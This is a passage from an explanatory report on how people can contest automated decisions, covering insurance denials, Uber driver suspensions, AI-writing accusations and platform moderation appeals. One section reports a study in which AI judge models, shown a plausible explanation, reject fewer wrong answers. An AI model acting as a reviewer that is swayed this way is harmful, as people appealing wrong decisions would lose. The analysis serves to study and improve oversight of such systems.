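Letting people change the details helped more than showing them the workings, though it took longer. The paper reports that all four pages did better than the list, but its figures show no clear gain from the static black-box page. The benefits did not depend on how educated people were or how much they knew about technology. Interactive explanations may not work everywhere, however. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) mentions a later study of car insurance in which interaction had the opposite effect.

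People who saw the bar chart answered more questions correctly but didn't feel that they understood the model any better. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart made them aware of how complicated the model was. An organisation that asked its customers whether they understood an explanation might therefore reject one that had helped them.

None of the pages changed how much people trusted the model, unlike the explanations in the Dublin court study, which raised trust. Some participants said they disliked leaving such a decision to a machine, or that a machine would miss exceptional cases. An explanation that informs people without raising their trust is probably better for somebody contesting a decision. But the participants were judging invented applicants, and nobody had to find or appeal against a wrong decision. Even with the best page, they got more than a third of the questions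 wrong, and the model was far simpler than many in use.

### What people ask to know

When people can ask their own questions about an AI system, they ask about much more than the model. Schmude and colleagues interviewed 24 people in Austria, including job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers. Each imagined voting on whether to adopt one of two systems. One would have predicted job-seekers' chances of finding work, to help counsellors decide what support to offer. The other was a wristband that detects when an older person falls. Participants could question a researcher for 15 minutes unaided, then for another 15 with a list of questions that AI developers and designers had suggested.

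Participants asked 187 questions about the system itself, 89 about how people would use it, 69 about its background and 43 about its data. The first figure overstates their interest in technical details, because many of those questions came straight from the experts' list. Without the list, people still asked which facts the employment system would consider and what mistakes the systems might make. Eighteen questions were about why anyone wanted to introduce the system, and most of these concerned the employment system. People who thought a system was risky tended to ask about its purpose, while those who saw little risk tended to ask how it worked. One participant asked whether there was a way to correct a result, and another asked whether there was a right of appeal.

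After getting answers to their questions, six people said they understood the system less well, sometimes because they now saw what they didn't know. Nine became more confident about their vote, but not because they felt they understood the system better. Some wanted to know how the researcher or their family would vote. Participants were judging a system in advance, so their questions may be a poor guide to what someone would ask after losing money because of it.

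The holiday-let interviews by Yurrita and colleagues come closer to that situation. Each interviewee got a warning letter from the city that mentioned a possible fine of up to €21,750. They then got a sheet describing the system's purpose, its data, the type of model, and the factors that had raised their risk score, such as "street code +3.87".

All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and they couldn't tell from the list of factors. Someone who may have a valid licence needs to know which rule the city thinks they broke, and they can't work that out from a number beside a street code. "Don't give me these numbers," one participant said. Many also asked for the policy behind the decision so that they could compare it with what they had done.

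Some people became interested in how the system worked only when they imagined that they had never rented out the home. It is hard to prove that something didn't happen, so challenging the system might be their best argument. What information people thought they could use depended on what they already knew. Those who knew little about AI mostly saw no use for technical information. Those who knew more asked about the data, because they could raise objections about bias or privacy. Only people with experience of fairness in AI thought they could use details of how the city had developed the model.

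Several people thought challenging the system itself would be more feasible for a group, because its members could compare cases, spot repeated errors and find an expert. That fits what happened in Arkansas and Idaho. An organisation could therefore put the reason for the decision and the relevant rule in the letter, and publish the technical record separately for advisers, journalists and groups of affected people. It shouldn't make individuals prove they need the technical record before reading it.

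Kolářová and Schmude explain that people ask about a system's purpose because they tend to see the system as acting for the institution that uses it. They want to know what the institution is trying to achieve and whether that is right. For the Austrian employment system, Kolářová and Schmude drafted one sheet giving arguments on both sides of whether a wrong classification could harm job-seekers, and another listing the principles the employment agency said it had followed. They suggest adding whether the agency kept to those principles in practice.

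Their argument rests on philosophy and earlier research, and they did not test the sheets on anyone. But people can hold an organisation to its stated purpose. If it claims that race plays no part in its decisions, someone with evidence to the contrary can ask for a review on that ground. In Idaho, the care programme's own rules said that it existed "to prevent unnecessary institutional placement". Sixteen participants claimed that cuts to their budgets put them at risk of ending up in an institution, an argument that did not require them to dispute any figure in the formula.

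## Saying how the output was used and who reviews it

Someone who understands a system's formula may still not know what the organisation did with its output. A bank's software might refuse a loan outright, or it might only put the application at the bottom of a loan officer's pile. The score could be the same either way, but if a loan officer looked at the application, the applicant also has to answer her reasons for refusing it.

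Private health insurers in the United States, for example, turn down millions of requests for treatment a year. Software often plays some part in these decisions, and a doctor or nurse may or may not look at the case.

### One prediction, four uses

Ruth, an invented patient, is 78 and recovering in a nursing home after breaking her hip. Her insurer's model compares her with past patients and predicts she will need 14 days there. On day 15 the insurer stops paying. Her physiotherapist's notes show that she can walk only ten metres with a frame and can't climb the stairs to her flat.

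| What the insurer did with the prediction | Whom Ruth should address | What she should argue |
|---|---|---|
| It decided the case: software ended the payments on day 15 | The insurer's appeals staff, asking for a clinician to decide | Nobody has assessed her, and her notes show that she isn't ready to leave |
| It set a default: payments end on day 15 unless a nurse extends them | The nurse who could have extended them | She meets the conditions for an extension |
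| It ranked her: a doctor looks first at patients who stay longer than predicted | The doctor who then refused | The doctor's medical reasons are wrong; the ranking only explains why the doctor opened her file |
| It was one item among several: a doctor considered it along with her notes | The same doctor | The doctor missed or misread something, or gave the prediction too much weight |

A default can look like a human decision. The insurer could truthfully tell Ruth that a nurse was responsible for her case, even if the nurse never opened the file. A nurse who does nothing also gives no reasons that Ruth could dispute. So Ruth needs to know what would have justified an extension, such as being unable to use the stairs at home, and whether anyone checked for it.

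A ranking can decide a case by itself when places are limited. Suppose an employer interviews the top 50 of 400 applicants, and a candidate comes 60th because her file wrongly shows four months of experience instead of four years. No recruiter rejected her, so there is no recruiter's judgement for her to contest. She should ask the employer to correct the entry, rank everyone again and tell her whether she reaches the top 50. If a recruiter reads all 400 applications and uses the ranking only to decide which to read first, a better rank may not help her much.

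Staff can also add mistakes. The nurse might have written "declines therapy" because Ruth missed two sessions with a fever. If that note led to the refusal, even the most detailed explanation of the model would not reveal the mistake. The notice should list what staff added as well as what the system produced. It should also name any other company whose output determined the decision, as SCHUFA's scores did for lenders.

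### What "a clinician decided" can mean

Unless software alone ended Ruth's payments, her insurer could write that a clinician made the final decision, but she would learn very little from that. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to sign off on more than 300,000 refusals in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. Even if the figure is right, doctors formally made those decisions.

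An organisation can show how much its reviewers contribute by publishing how often they change the AI's output, along with an estimate of how often that output is wrong. Both figures are needed because staff who rarely disagree with a very accurate system may be doing their job properly. But if 100 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong and staff change only 20, 80 wrong decisions still go out even if every change fixes a mistake.

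A specific sentence would be more useful to Ruth: "Our model predicted 14 days. On 3 May a nurse read your physiotherapist's notes of 28 April and decided not to extend your stay, because you were making good progress." She could reply that notes from 2 May describe a setback. She would know that the nurse had not seen them, so she could argue from new evidence without accusing anyone of poor judgement.

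### How often insurers reverse their refusals

Many American insurers require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they pay for it. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) provides the latest figures, which cover non-urgent requests to the largest insurers in 2025. Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to Medicare's public insurance, and the Marketplace sells policies under the Affordable Care Act.

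| Type of insurance | Requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Federal Marketplace | 18% | 43% |

People appealed 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, up from 7.5% in 2019. The 2024 figure is still the latest because the insurers did not have to publish how many denials people appealed. The share ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. KFF counted 4.1 million full or partial denials in 2024, which implies about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, so roughly 9% of all denials were fully or partly reversed.

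The 67% for 2025 and the 80.7% for 2024 measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean a sharp fall. The 2024 figure covers every Medicare Advantage insurer and counts partial reversals. The 2025 figure is an average for six large insurers, weighted by membership, and leaves out urgent requests.

Neither set of figures separates decisions that involved AI from those that didn't. An insurer reports a denial the same way whether software issued it, a nurse left a default in place or a doctor wrote it from scratch, so nobody can tell from these data whether patients appeal AI-assisted denials more often or win those appeals more often. If insurers recorded the output's role in each denial, using categories like those in Ruth's table, researchers could at least compare reversal rates.

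### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known dispute over an output's role concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary naviHealth had developed it. The plaintiffs allege that the company used the predictions to override patients' doctors and pressured staff to keep stays close to the predicted length. UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps to plan care, and that its medical directors make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules.

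In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. The contract claim relies on documents in which the insurer promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. If the plaintiffs can show that software made them instead, UnitedHealth may have broken its promise even where the predicted length of stay was medically right. A patient could hardly raise that argument without knowing what the output was used for. The judge had to assume the allegations were true at that stage, so the ruling contains no finding about how UnitedHealth used nH Predict.

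The plaintiffs also allege that the tool has an error rate of over 90%, because patients won more than 90% of the appeals against its denials. But that is the reversal rate among appealed denials, not the error rate across all denials. The plaintiffs say that roughly 0.2% of patients appeal. At that rate, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, and the other 9,980 denials would not be examined.

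*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on insurers' internal documents. It found that the share of requests for care after a hospital stay that UnitedHealthcare denied rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of its process during those years, so automation is a plausible cause, but the company could also have changed its coverage policies or the checks it asked its staff to make.

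### AI in Medicare's public insurance

Traditional Medicare, the public version, used to require prior authorisation for few services. On 1 January 2026 the government began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. According to KFF, the trial tests AI and similar technology on requests for services that the government considers vulnerable to fraud or abuse, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds and implants that stimulate nerves. The agency that runs Medicare has said that licensed clinicians, not machines, will make the final decision to refuse a request. A patient would still want to know whether the clinician started from her records or from the software's recommendation to refuse.

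Nobody seems to have published figures on appeals under WISeR yet. When they appear, people will probably compare them with older results from traditional Medicare, which vary widely by service. The last column below is the product of the other two for 2022.

| Service | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
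| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

If patients under WISeR win 60% of their appeals, that rate could reflect the kind of service rather than the AI. A fair test would compare it with the rate for the same services in similar states that did not join the trial.

### When software closes a driver's account

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for incidents between 2018 and 2022 in which, it found, software cut off some drivers' income without anyone at Uber reviewing the decision first. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the case. Uber's systems suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed accounts when low ratings persisted. The authority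 also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that passed on 171 drivers' complaints, explains that the suspensions counted as automated because human intervention was completely absent.

Uber has appealed, and no court has yet made a final ruling. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company denies ever automating permanent closures and says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber also says it closed only 126 European accounts over low ratings in 2021, and that drivers could dispute a suspension. The authority accepts that Uber has stopped the violations.

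Letting a driver dispute a suspension afterwards doesn't fully address the authority's complaint that a person should have reviewed the case first. One of the fraud signals was an unnecessary detour. Suppose the police had closed a road and a driver took the long way round. An employee who checked with him before suspending the account could have cleared this up before he lost a day's work. If he can only appeal later, he needs to know which trip raised the suspicion so that he can find proof of the closure. He also needs to know that no person has considered the closure, because otherwise he may think Uber has already rejected his explanation.

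The fine doesn't show how many suspensions were mistaken, and it doesn't compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them get their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

In an earlier case in Amsterdam, Uber had staff review dismissals, but the Court of Appeal found their involvement little more than symbolic. *Uber fined €584,000 in robo-firing case for lack of transparency* describes how missing information about the process obstructed the drivers' challenges. The court had ordered Uber to explain itself, and when Uber didn't comply, a judge made it pay €584,000 in penalties. The money went to the dismissed drivers, and Uber owed another €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

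### Do reviewers defer to the output?

Human review protects people only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the system when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists got about 80% of the scans right when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

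Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania did better when a technical fault led the county's software to show some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault and sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to override a score.

The hotline staff had taken the call and could look up the family's records, so they had other evidence to weigh against the score. The radiologists had only the scan that the AI had supposedly read. This may explain much of the difference, though the jobs differ in other ways too. It suggests that reviewers will often agree with the output if they get only that and the system's input data, and that adding Ruth's physiotherapy notes would give them a basis for disagreeing. Neither study involved appeals.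 Someone hearing an appeal has a reason to doubt the output because the affected person disputes it, but may also be reluctant to overrule colleagues.

### Whether the reviewer should see the original output

An organisation could hide the AI's output from the reviewer so that the reviewer doesn't defer to it. No published trial seems to have tested whether this changes how many real appeals succeed. The nearest evidence is from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which compared several ways of presenting AI advice. People accepted wrong advice less often when the design made them think for themselves, for instance by answering before they saw the advice, than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. However, people liked those designs less.

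Hiding the output from a reviewer isn't enough if the file is wrong. A reviewer who doesn't see the bank's refusal will still read in Aisha's file that her income is $2,400.

Reviewers also need to see the output at some point, because the person may be arguing that it was biased or that staff misused it. A sensible compromise would be for the reviewer to read the file and the person's new evidence, write down a provisional decision, and only then open the original output and reasons. If she then changes her mind, she should record why. An organisation can test this procedure against another by using invented appeals whose right answers it knows. To detect a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of wrong refusals that reviewers reverse, it would need about 150 reviews of wrong refusals under each procedure. It would also need a similar number of reviews of correct refusals to check that reviewers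 haven't merely become more lenient.

### Which reviewers people prefer

People tend to like having a human involved. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people to judge how a city might detect illegal holiday lets. In some versions an AI system decided alone, and in others it decided together with a person. The researchers also varied whether the system followed rules or estimated probabilities, and whether its data were public.

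Participants rated a person and AI together as more able and more benevolent than AI alone, and an exploratory analysis suggested that they may also have thought the pair had more integrity. The type of model and the source of the data made no clear difference on their own. People who rated the decision-makers as more able and honest also tended to rate the process as fairer.

However, adding a human supervisor did not significantly change fairness ratings in two earlier experiments, the one about Kim's refused loan and another that Yurrita and colleagues cite. People may see less value in a supervisor than in someone who takes part in every decision, but the studies also differed in other ways.

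Lyons and colleagues examined appeals more directly in *What's the Appeal?* (2022). They asked people to choose between review processes that differed in who reviewed the decision, how the review worked and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer, and they rated a human review with participation as the fairest. Some said they thought such a review gave them the best chance of winning. They may be right, but this study and the experiment on holiday lets measured preferences and perceived fairness, and neither had a reviewer decide real appeals.

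### When AI hears the appeal

An organisation could also have an AI model decide appeals, which would be cheaper and could produce an answer within minutes. There seems to be no evidence on how accurately AI decides real appeals, but an experiment on AI judges identifies a likely problem. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 AI models images, including medical scans and charts, each with a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. The models also judged the same answers accompanied by a plausible explanation written by another model.

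| | Answer alone | Answer with a plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that the AI judges rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Right answers that the AI judges rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% |

The explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. On average, they did not make the judges clearly better or worse at telling the two apart. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect as plain explanations, so this can happen even when nobody is trying to deceive the judge. Generic text with no details about the case did not have this effect.

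In an appeal, the "answer" would be the original refusal and the explanation would be the organisation's reasons for it. An AI reviewer that behaved like these judges would reverse about 42 of every 100 wrong refusals without reading the reasons, but only about 30 after reading them. The organisation might not notice, because the reviewer's overall accuracy could still rise. If one appealed refusal in ten were wrong, accuracy would rise from about 73% to 82%, because the reviewer would uphold more of the correct refusals.

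These figures come from questions about images. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they were shown explanations, and newer models may do better. But warning the judges to be careful, or having them solve the problem first, gave only limited protection, and how much depended on the model, so an organisation shouldn't assume an instruction will fix this. It should test its chosen model on past appeals with known answers, with and without the original reasons, and report results separately for right and wrong refusals.

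Until such tests exist, an organisation could let AI grant appeals but not reject them. A person would hear every appeal the AI had not granted, without seeing the AI's opinion. Some people would win appeals they should have lost, which would cost the organisation money, but nobody would lose without a person having considered their appeal.

### What the reviewer needs

Telling Ruth how her insurer used the prediction helps her only if the reviewer can act on her reply. The reviewer needs her evidence, including anything that arrived after the first decision. If the appeals system sends the reviewer only the fields the model used, the physiotherapist's notes may never reach him.

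The reviewer also needs the power to reverse the decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that EU regulators' guidelines require human involvement to be "not a token review". Draft guidance from the Dutch regulator adds that reviewers must use their power to overrule when a case warrants it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The regulator also found that nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention, so a notice should mention it. An organisation can undermine a reviewer's power to overrule without formally removing it, for example by allowing only five minutes per case or requiring a manager's signature only for reversals.

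Outside scrutiny may make reviewers more careful. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care and the Marketplace have no such automatic step. KFF reports that the health department's inspector general has suggested this encourages Medicare Advantage insurers to look harder at the first appeal, which would help explain their higher reversal rate. Automatic review can't fully explain the differences in reversal rates, because UnitedHealth overturned 81% of appealed denials in Medicaid, while other large Medicaid insurers overturned 22% to 48%.

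Finally, the reviewer should have to answer the points the person raised. If Ruth writes that she can't climb the stairs to her flat, "we have reviewed your case and our decision stands" doesn't tell her whether anyone read her letter. A proper answer might be that the insurer accepts the physiotherapist's notes but believes she could continue her therapy at home, because her file lists a ground-floor address. Ruth could then respond with proof that she moved out of that flat two years ago.

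## Contesting a finding that a rule was broken

A platform that removes a post or closes an account claims that someone broke a rule, and so does a university that fails an essay because software judged that AI had written it. Ruth's insurer makes no such claim when it stops paying for her care. Disputes over rule-breaking are about something that has already happened, and the accused person usually knows more about it than anyone else.

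In a hypothetical case, Leila posts ten photographs from an exhibition about the 1930s on her museum's social media page, and the platform removes the post for "violating our standards". She might guess that the problem is a nude statue in the second photo and argue in her appeal that the statue is art. If the platform tells her that the seventh photo broke its rule against praising dangerous organisations, she can reply that the photo shows a Nazi rally and that her caption condemns it.

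| Accusation | The rule | The exact item | Context that might clear the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leila's post broke the rules | No praise for dangerous organisations | The seventh photo | The caption and the exhibition's labels |
| A closed account used a false name | People must use their real names | The name on the profile | An identity document |
| A student's essay was written by AI | No generated text, though spelling checkers are allowed | Paragraphs four to six | Drafts and a version history |

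### What a platform has to tell people

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to send "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict someone's content or account. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists what Article 17 requires in this statement: what the restriction is, where it applies and for how long, the facts the platform relied on, whether it used automated means, the rule it applied and why the content falls under it, and how to seek redress. The list does not expressly require the platform to mark the passage or image at fault, though Leila's platform probably could not explain its decision properly without mentioning the seventh photo.

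Platforms' moderation decisions usually enforce their own rules, so a person who knows the law well may still have no idea what she did wrong. In the first half of 2025, 99% of these decisions enforced platforms' terms and conditions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

Platforms also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) report in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* that the eight largest social media platforms submitted 630 million for the second half of 2025. They cite several earlier studies which found that platforms mostly gave a breach of their terms as the reason without specifying the provision. X, Facebook and Instagram also contradicted themselves by reporting a great deal of fully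 automated moderation in their summary reports but not in the database. The message to a user may be more detailed than the database entry, so these studies can't show how many people weren't given a specific reason.

### Drafts, version history and overruling evidence

Suppose a university accuses Tom of handing in an AI-written essay because a detector flagged it. The detector read his essay correctly, so he has no input error to fix, and a list of the words that raised his score would not prove who wrote them. He also has no original to compare his essay with, as he would in a plagiarism case.

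Freiesleben and colleagues explain overruling evidence with a similar case. If a professor accuses a student of cheating, the student can produce drafts from the time, handwritten notes, or a version history (the word processor's record of how the text grew). The professor takes these into account, whereas a detector uses only the features its designers chose.

They define the idea precisely. Let X be the features that the system used and E some further facts. The system decides against a person if the probability of cheating, given what it knows, is above a threshold τ. E is overruling evidence for a person with features x and further facts e if

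d_X(x) ≠ d_{X,E}(x, e)

where d_X is the decision that the first set of facts warrants and d_{X,E} is the decision that both sets warrant together. The first decision may have been right given X alone. The person wins because the university should use all the evidence available, a principle that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out in 1947.

In this invented example, students hand in 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. The detector flags 80 of those and 20 of the 900 that students wrote themselves, including Tom's. The university, which punishes any student who is more than 75% likely to have cheated, then asks the 100 flagged students for a version history.

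| | Cheated | Honest | Chance of having cheated | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged students | 80 | 20 | 80% | Punish |
| Those with a convincing version history | 12 | 18 | 40% | Clear |
| Those without one | 68 | 2 | 97% | Punish |

If Tom has a version history, the university clears him. It now punishes two honest students and lets off 12 who cheated, so the number of wrong decisions about flagged students falls from 20 to 14.

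More evidence can increase the expected number of wrong decisions, even when the system estimates the probabilities perfectly. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a theorem that it can't, but the theorem is too general as stated. Suppose the extra evidence had instead split the 100 flagged students into 50 who were 90% likely to have cheated and 50 who were 70% likely. The university would clear the second group, 35 of whom cheated, and still punish five honest students in the first, making 40 wrong decisions instead of 20. The harm by the university's own standard would still fall, from 60 units to 50, because a threshold of 75% implies that punishing an honest student is three times as bad as letting off a cheat. This supports hearing more evidence, but an organisation shouldn't promise that it will always reduce the number of mistakes.

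How much a version history proves depends on how easily a cheat can fake one. If 60 of the 80 cheats retyped their AI text slowly enough to look genuine, then 60 of the 78 students with a history (77%) would have cheated, and Tom would lose. The university also now thinks the two honest students without a history are 97% likely to be guilty, when they may only have written offline or lost a file. A university should therefore accept other evidence, such as a conversation in which the student explains the essay's argument.

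Freiesleben and colleagues point out that overruling evidence reverses the usual roles, since the affected person has to explain why the new facts matter and then negotiate. That seems reasonable for a loan applicant but is harder to defend when an institution has accused someone, particularly if its only evidence is a score. Freiesleben and colleagues think decision makers should be most willing to listen when the model performs poorly or its prediction about the person is uncertain. A university could follow that advice by telling students the detector's error rate along with the passages it flagged.

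Nobody seems to have published how often each kind of evidence succeeds in AI cheating cases. Universities could find out if they recorded, for every accusation, what evidence the student presented and how the case ended. They would also need to record cases in which a student with good evidence accepted the penalty.

The same idea applies to closed accounts. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) begins with Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended when it required people to use their real names. He had a good idea of what had gone wrong. In such a case, an identity document would be enough to overrule the finding, but only if the appeal form lets people attach one. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the European Commission's preliminary finding that Meta, which owns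 Facebook and Instagram, does not give users adequate ways to challenge moderation decisions, partly because people did not seem able to add explanations or supporting evidence to their appeals.

### How often platforms reverse themselves

Platforms reverse far more moderation decisions than any court does. The European Commission reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to platforms in the DSA's first two years, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) warns that such a total can't be used to check any single platform.

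Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives EU figures for January to June 2025, broken down by rule. The last two columns, calculated from Meta's counts, are approximate because some complaints concerned earlier removals and some restorations followed earlier complaints.

| Reason for the action | Removed or closed | Complaints | Restored after a complaint | Complaints as a share of removals | Restorations as a share of complaints |
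|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 396,344 | 218,366 | 13.7% | 55.1% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 | 21.4% | 11.6% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 312,166 | 54,020 | 23.0% | 17.3% |
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 389,031 | 105,829 | 3.6% | 27.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 41,393 | 38,730 | 2.6% | 93.6% |
| All ordinary posts | 23,800,120 | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 9.5% | 34.9% |
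| Closed accounts, all reasons | 108,743,431 | 3,802,328 | 861,537 | 3.5% | 22.7% |

People complained about hateful-conduct removals eight times as often as about cybersecurity removals, but won about an eighth as often. The higher success rate for cybersecurity complaints looks like the result of a technical fault. Meta's matching software removes copies of anything Meta has already judged to break a rule, so one wrong entry on its list could take down thousands of harmless posts. If that happened here, correcting the entry and restoring every copy would help far more people than waiting for each of them to complain.

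The low success rate for hateful conduct is harder to interpret. Many people who complained may simply have disagreed with the rule. But context also matters more for hateful language than for spam. Somebody may repeat a slur to condemn it, and a reviewer who doesn't see the context will probably uphold the removal. Meta reports that it decided half of all complaints by owners of posts and accounts on Facebook and Instagram within 0.9 hours. A quick decision helps anyone who has lost an account by mistake, but it leaves little time to gather evidence.

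Meta also publishes how often it later restored posts that its software had acted on. The rate was 23.1% for posts in Italian and 9.7% for posts in Polish. The software may be worse at Italian, or Italian speakers may complain more. Meta notes that it restores some posts for reasons other than error, and that some errors never lead to a restoration.

Success rates also differ by the kind of complaint. Facebook restored 35% of the removed posts whose owners complained, but when other users complained that it had left up posts they had reported, it removed only 10% of those posts. Leila could learn little about her chances from a rate that combined the two.

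Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* uses the platforms' official reports to calculate reversal rates for the second half of 2025. TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints and YouTube in 9.6% of 7.0 million, while Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but not their outcomes. These rates don't reliably show which platform makes more mistakes, because each platform counts complaints differently. Trujillo and colleagues found problems with consistency and completeness in the reports of all eight platforms they examined for the same period.

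Even for a small platform, the approval rate for appeals depends on which appeals are counted. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, approved 3,488 appeals from users and rejected 3,935, and another 865 were duplicates. Its published approval rate is 42%, but it would be 47% without the duplicates.

Complaining can also be risky, because the DSA lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly file plainly unfounded complaints. Maynard counts 1.5 million such suspensions by YouTube in six months. People who don't know which rule they supposedly broke are more likely to file complaints that look unfounded.

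### When the claim identifies the material

YouTube's Content ID system gives people much more detail about the disputed material than most removal notices do. It compares each upload with music and video files that copyright holders supplied. When it finds a match, it shows the uploader which work it matched and where that work appears in the upload, so she can listen to that part and check whether she has a licence.

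YouTube's first copyright transparency report recorded about 722 million Content ID claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million of them (0.5%) and won 60% of those disputes, so about 2.2 million claims (0.3% of the total) were withdrawn.

Identifying the material may still be useful even though few uploaders file disputes. Most matches are probably right, and a claim often leaves the video online and only redirects its advertising income, so many uploaders have little to gain from a dispute. The claimant is the first to judge a dispute, and the uploader wins automatically if the claimant doesn't answer within 30 days. Some of the 60% may therefore be disputes that uploaders won only because the claimant didn't reply.

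### Winning because the platform sent nothing

Defaults matter even more in the EU's out-of-court system, which lets people take a dispute to an independent body after a platform has decided against them. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. The Centre asks the platform for the disputed content, and if nothing arrives within 30 days, it may decide for the user without seeing the content (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

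Between April 2025 and March 2026, it made 10,285 decisions. In 7,378 of them, or 72%, the user won by default. Its staff reviewed the content in the other 2,907, overturning the platform's decision in 1,714 and upholding it in 1,193. Users therefore won 88% of all decisions, but only 59% of those in which staff reviewed the content.

Even 59% is too high for someone in Leila's position, because most of the reviewed cases came from people who wanted a platform to take down somebody else's post, and the body overturned 63% of those decisions. The body overturned 52% of the nearly 600 decisions it could review about removing a user's own post, and about a third of the fewer than 150 decisions about closing an account.

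According to Maynard's figures, out-of-court bodies decided against large platforms in 85.5% of 7,770 disputes in the second half of 2025. That rate is close to 88%, so it probably includes many defaults. The European Commission reports a lower rate, 52% of closed cases, for the first half of 2025, but doesn't report how many were defaults. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* treats the 52% as evidence that platforms had wrongly upheld decisions, which is fair only if the bodies looked at the content.

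Most of the defaults involve closed accounts. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts. Appeals Centre Europe asks platforms for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but they sometimes reply that they can't find it or send only the profile description. A platform that can't show an independent reviewer what the user did wrong is unlikely to have shown the user.

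A default decision may not get the account back either, because the body's decisions are not binding. Platforms also don't consistently report whether they have carried them out. Users sometimes did better when the body could see the content. TikTok had suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, but the reviewers read the post and found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok accepted their decision. A Czech photographer got a nude picture back on Facebook after the reviewers noticed that he had blurred it as Meta's rules required. He submitted the dispute in December 2025, and Meta restored the photo in March 2026.

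Some people have got their accounts back through publicity. More than 500 people complained to the BBC in 2025 about bans on Instagram and Facebook, and Meta often reversed a ban when the BBC raised it, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. Those reversals suggest that a second review would have helped others, though the BBC presumably chose strong cases.

People can also contest a finding through Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews some of the company's most difficult decisions. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* says the board will examine, for the first time, the company's approach to disabling accounts. The board picks a few cases that raise wider questions, so the share of decisions it overturns doesn't show an ordinary user's chances of winning. But the board can recommend changes to the notices that everyone receives.

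### When an appeal changes nothing

A right to appeal raised people's ratings of the procedure in the experiment about Kim's refused loan, but an earlier experiment on Facebook moderation found no such benefit. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of the appeals made people see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control.

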